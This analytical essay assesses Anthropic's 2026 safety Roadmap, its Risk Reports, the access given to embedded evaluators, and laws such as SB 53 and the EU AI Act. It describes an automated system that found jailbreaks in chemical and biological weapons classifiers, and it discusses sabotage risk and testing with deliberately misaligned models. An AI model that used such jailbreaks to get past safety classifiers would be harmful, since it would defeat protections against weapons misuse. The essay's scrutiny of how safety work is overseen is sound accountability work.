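### An automated attacker, ahead of schedule

Anthropic's red-teaming goal was to find jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bug bounty participants combined. It wanted to prepare for more sophisticated attackers, eventually including large state-sponsored teams. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed because this was a research problem.

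Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. The system used the same eight questions against three generations of production classifiers, which gave 24 comparisons. It beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is the best evidence so far that the Roadmap can accompany real progress. The comparison used human attackers, and Anthropic had published its doubts in advance. But the 24 comparisons reuse eight questions, so they aren't independent. Even where the system beat the best submission, it may not have matched everything the participants found together, because they might have discovered several weaknesses while it exploited one very well. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were more substantial overall, and plans to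 publish more detail.

The bounty participants also may not have been the toughest opponents available. The UK AI Security Institute had announced its own automated attack technique in February, the month Anthropic set the goal, so automated attacks were already feasible. AI models also kept improving throughout the year. Anthropic may have finished early because it worked well, because the target was easy, or because better models made the work easier.

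The weaknesses a good automated attacker finds remain a risk until someone fixes them. If the best human submissions were serious jailbreaks, a capable adversary with a similar system could find equally serious ones in a day or two. The goal concerned Anthropic's ability to find weaknesses, so meeting it doesn't show that the classifiers became harder to beat.

### Goals that moved or ended

One of the moonshot projects was to build a small prototype of Anthropic's research systems under extreme security, including networks isolated from the outside world and matching physical protections. In April, Anthropic promised an inventory of the components the prototype would need, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it postponed this to 30 September and moved the resources to ordinary security improvements. Anthropic had also come to doubt that isolated networks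 were feasible within one or two years.

In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had finished the inventory, started putting some of the controls into production and built prototypes to measure how much the isolation would slow people down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it hadn't focused on the matching physical protections, because it had prioritized other work.

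The postponement may well have improved security. Anthropic moved resources from more prominent measures to ordinary security, which Karnofsky thought it had neglected. But the same flexibility also let Anthropic call the project broadly successful without one of its original parts.

The retired alignment goal is harder to defend. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. It had also promised to assess its models' behaviour and thoroughly test its own arguments that they were aligned. Anthropic kept the Constitution public and up to date, assessed its models' behaviour and studied their internal workings (interpretability). It also tested its arguments, partly with deliberately misaligned models, but admitted that it did so less extensively than it had intended.

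In February Anthropic had been highly confident about the parts of the behavioural assessments that didn't depend on interpretability, including testing its arguments, so its shortfall was in work it had expected to finish. It also stopped routinely checking training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The data may have been fine, but the check was meant to find only inconsistencies that Claude itself could detect, so it could have missed subtler problems.

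Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after its deadline, while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most useful. It was more open with its critics than the firms whose 2020 emissions targets disappeared, because it explained what it had and hadn't done. But the October Roadmap contained no new alignment goal with a deadline. Anthropic kept a promise to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on a new one.

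### Who marks the work?

Anthropic chooses the goals, redacts parts of them and decides whether it has met them. GovAI says the company will "effectively be grading its own homework", but thinks the Roadmap makes Anthropic's plans and progress easier to assess. GovAI suggests that Anthropic commit to working with independent reviewers, which would encourage suitable organisations to form. All full-time staff receive the unredacted Roadmap and can do some of the checking, but they would be criticising their own employer.

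thezvi sees the Roadmap as a plan of action that outsiders can't treat as a set of commitments. He likes some of the details but finds even the ambitious goals inadequate for AI that could automate AI research, since they do little about a rapid loss of control. Some of the wording is also forgiving. Anthropic promises to "move toward" comprehensive internal monitoring and to complete a "strong majority" of its security improvements. In October it added a goal to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by January 2027, or else explain why it hadn't.

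His concern about timing became more relevant in November, when Anthropic declared in its stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. According to the Roadmap, Anthropic expected to finish most of its goals by the time its models could automate or dramatically accelerate research, perhaps as early as 2027. But the monitoring and attack-investigation goals weren't due until January. The embarrassment of missing a deadline can't make the company prepare in time if the deadline comes after the danger.

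### Risk Reports and the right to demand a review

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. It must describe the risk that remains after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and disclose missed Roadmap goals and noteworthy changes to safeguards. Anthropic must also analyse the risks of any significantly more capable public model when it releases the model. It has 30 days to do so for an internal model that it finds significantly riskier.

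Anthropic can release a model even if the report doesn't reach a favourable conclusion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, which gives internal critics some protection against secrecy. Until July 2026 all regular-clearance staff were entitled to the full report, but they now receive a version with minimal redactions.

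Anthropic must commission an outside review if a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model past the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether a model has crossed that threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can find that a report is significantly redacted. In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust has made no publicly known requests, but it can ask for a private review, so outsiders might never learn of one.

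The November declaration could soon make an outside review compulsory. Anthropic published its last Risk Report in August, so the next is due by February 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of her colleagues' report and the company's policy. Her conclusion couldn't trigger a compulsory review, because the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic.

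Anthropic has also invited reviews that its policy didn't require. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, appeared four months before the policy introduced Risk Reports. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage.

In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its work on the report, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it hid how close the company was to a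 figure that mattered for its threshold.

Yet readers had to take much of METR's own analysis on trust. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

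Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern about helping others accelerate is reasonable, but redacting the details also serves a company's interest in keeping its methods from competitors. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions the safety concern alone would justify.

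### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

An embedded evaluator can look for problems that a company didn't include in its report. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. McCandlish says this arrangement is separate from the METR assessment published in November, for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

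Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Anthropic may make exceptions for architecture. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without its approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed.

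In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was working with Anthropic on a partnership to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

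By 30 November, Johnson reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture were all embedded with "employee-like access". Anthropic may have expanded the arrangements in the six weeks in between, or the description may have obscured differences between the arrangements. Anyone relying on a favourable review from SecureBio or Accenture should check whether the reviewer needed permission to publish it.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the analogy is imperfect. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can proceed despite their objections, while a bank must accept examiners chosen by a regulator that can order it to change. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers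 published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Still, METR's new access makes it harder for Anthropic to understate its risks. It might also help uncover a problem like the disabled biology filters, if METR has time to test safeguards as well as read about them.

### What the law adds

A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks its reputation. Once a law requires it to follow its own framework, it also risks investigation and fines.

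| Law | Main duties | Dates | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks; report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
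| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025; the Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's framework duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

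The European Commission can fine a company, demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require stronger safeguards, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Illinois's SB 315 will add an audit requirement, which would address a weakness in self-reporting if the auditors test the safeguards and don't just check the documents.

In the worked example, a legal penalty could lead the company to keep a promise it would otherwise break. When competition doubled the cost of delay, the company broke its promise over a safeguard that would be four months late, because the extra effort cost 35 and breaking the promise cost only 30. If the law raises the cost of breaking the promise to 50, the company makes the effort for safeguards up to 4.75 months late, up from 3.75, which includes this one. It would still break its promise over a safeguard that would be two years late,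 because the effort would cost 435.

The penalty fails if the company can conveniently misread its test for less than it costs to make the effort. Misreading cost 28 in the earlier example and the effort now costs 35, so the law would also have to raise the cost of misreading above 35. California's ban on misleading statements could help, as could outside evaluators who see the results. Fines for breaking a framework and independent measurement therefore work better together than either does alone.

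California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation may be too small to deter a large developer. Anthropic's share offering raised $81 billion. A public finding that it broke the law could cost the company far more than the fine by alarming customers and investors or giving them grounds to sue. The European penalty could be large even without those effects, up to €600 million for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

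The laws also don't make everything in a company's voluntary policy enforceable. If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wouldn't automatically violate its duty to follow its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, although a misleading public statement about the risk might still violate SB 53.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less or to make its promises vaguer. thezvi asks whether Anthropic turned commitments into goals to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI defended itself by explaining what it had meant by its framework, which shows how ambiguous wording can help a company.

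The timing of the revisions gives this worry limited support. xAI changed some promises from "will" to "may" in August 2025, and Google DeepMind replaced specific wording with general language before California's governor signed SB 53 that September. Both companies could have anticipated regulation, but they weakened their promises without an American law in force. At Anthropic, Karnofsky began pushing for the February 2026 rewrite seven months before the signing, so SB 53 is unlikely to have been its main cause.

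The rewrite did make Anthropic's plans for dangerous future models much vaguer, replacing fixed safety levels with "strong arguments" that catastrophe was unlikely. Later revisions, all made while SB 53 was in force, were more mixed. In April, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold meant twice the rate of overall AI progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. In May, it specified what kind of expert a model would have to replace to meet the threshold for novel weapons.

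In July, Anthropic added that AI would have to speed up overall progress, not just offset a slowdown from other causes. It also began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. The threshold definitions became clearer, but two of the changes also made a threshold harder to reach. That month, Anthropic similarly clarified in its Roadmap that the 90-day deadline for publishing a revised Constitution would start only when it deployed a model trained on that Constitution.

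These few revisions suggest that a company can reduce its obligations with precise definitions that cover fewer cases, as well as with vague language. SB 53 can expose such changes when they affect the framework a company uses to comply, because the company has to publish its reasons. But the law lets each company decide how demanding that framework is. Companies have less to gain from a weak framework under the EU's approach, because the Commission can judge whether they have adequately reduced the risk.

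Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on the speed of AI development. Such rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so he has a commercial interest in them alongside his stated concern for safety. They would leave Anthropic less room to set its own obligations if lawmakers wrote the standards and someone outside the company judged whether it met them.
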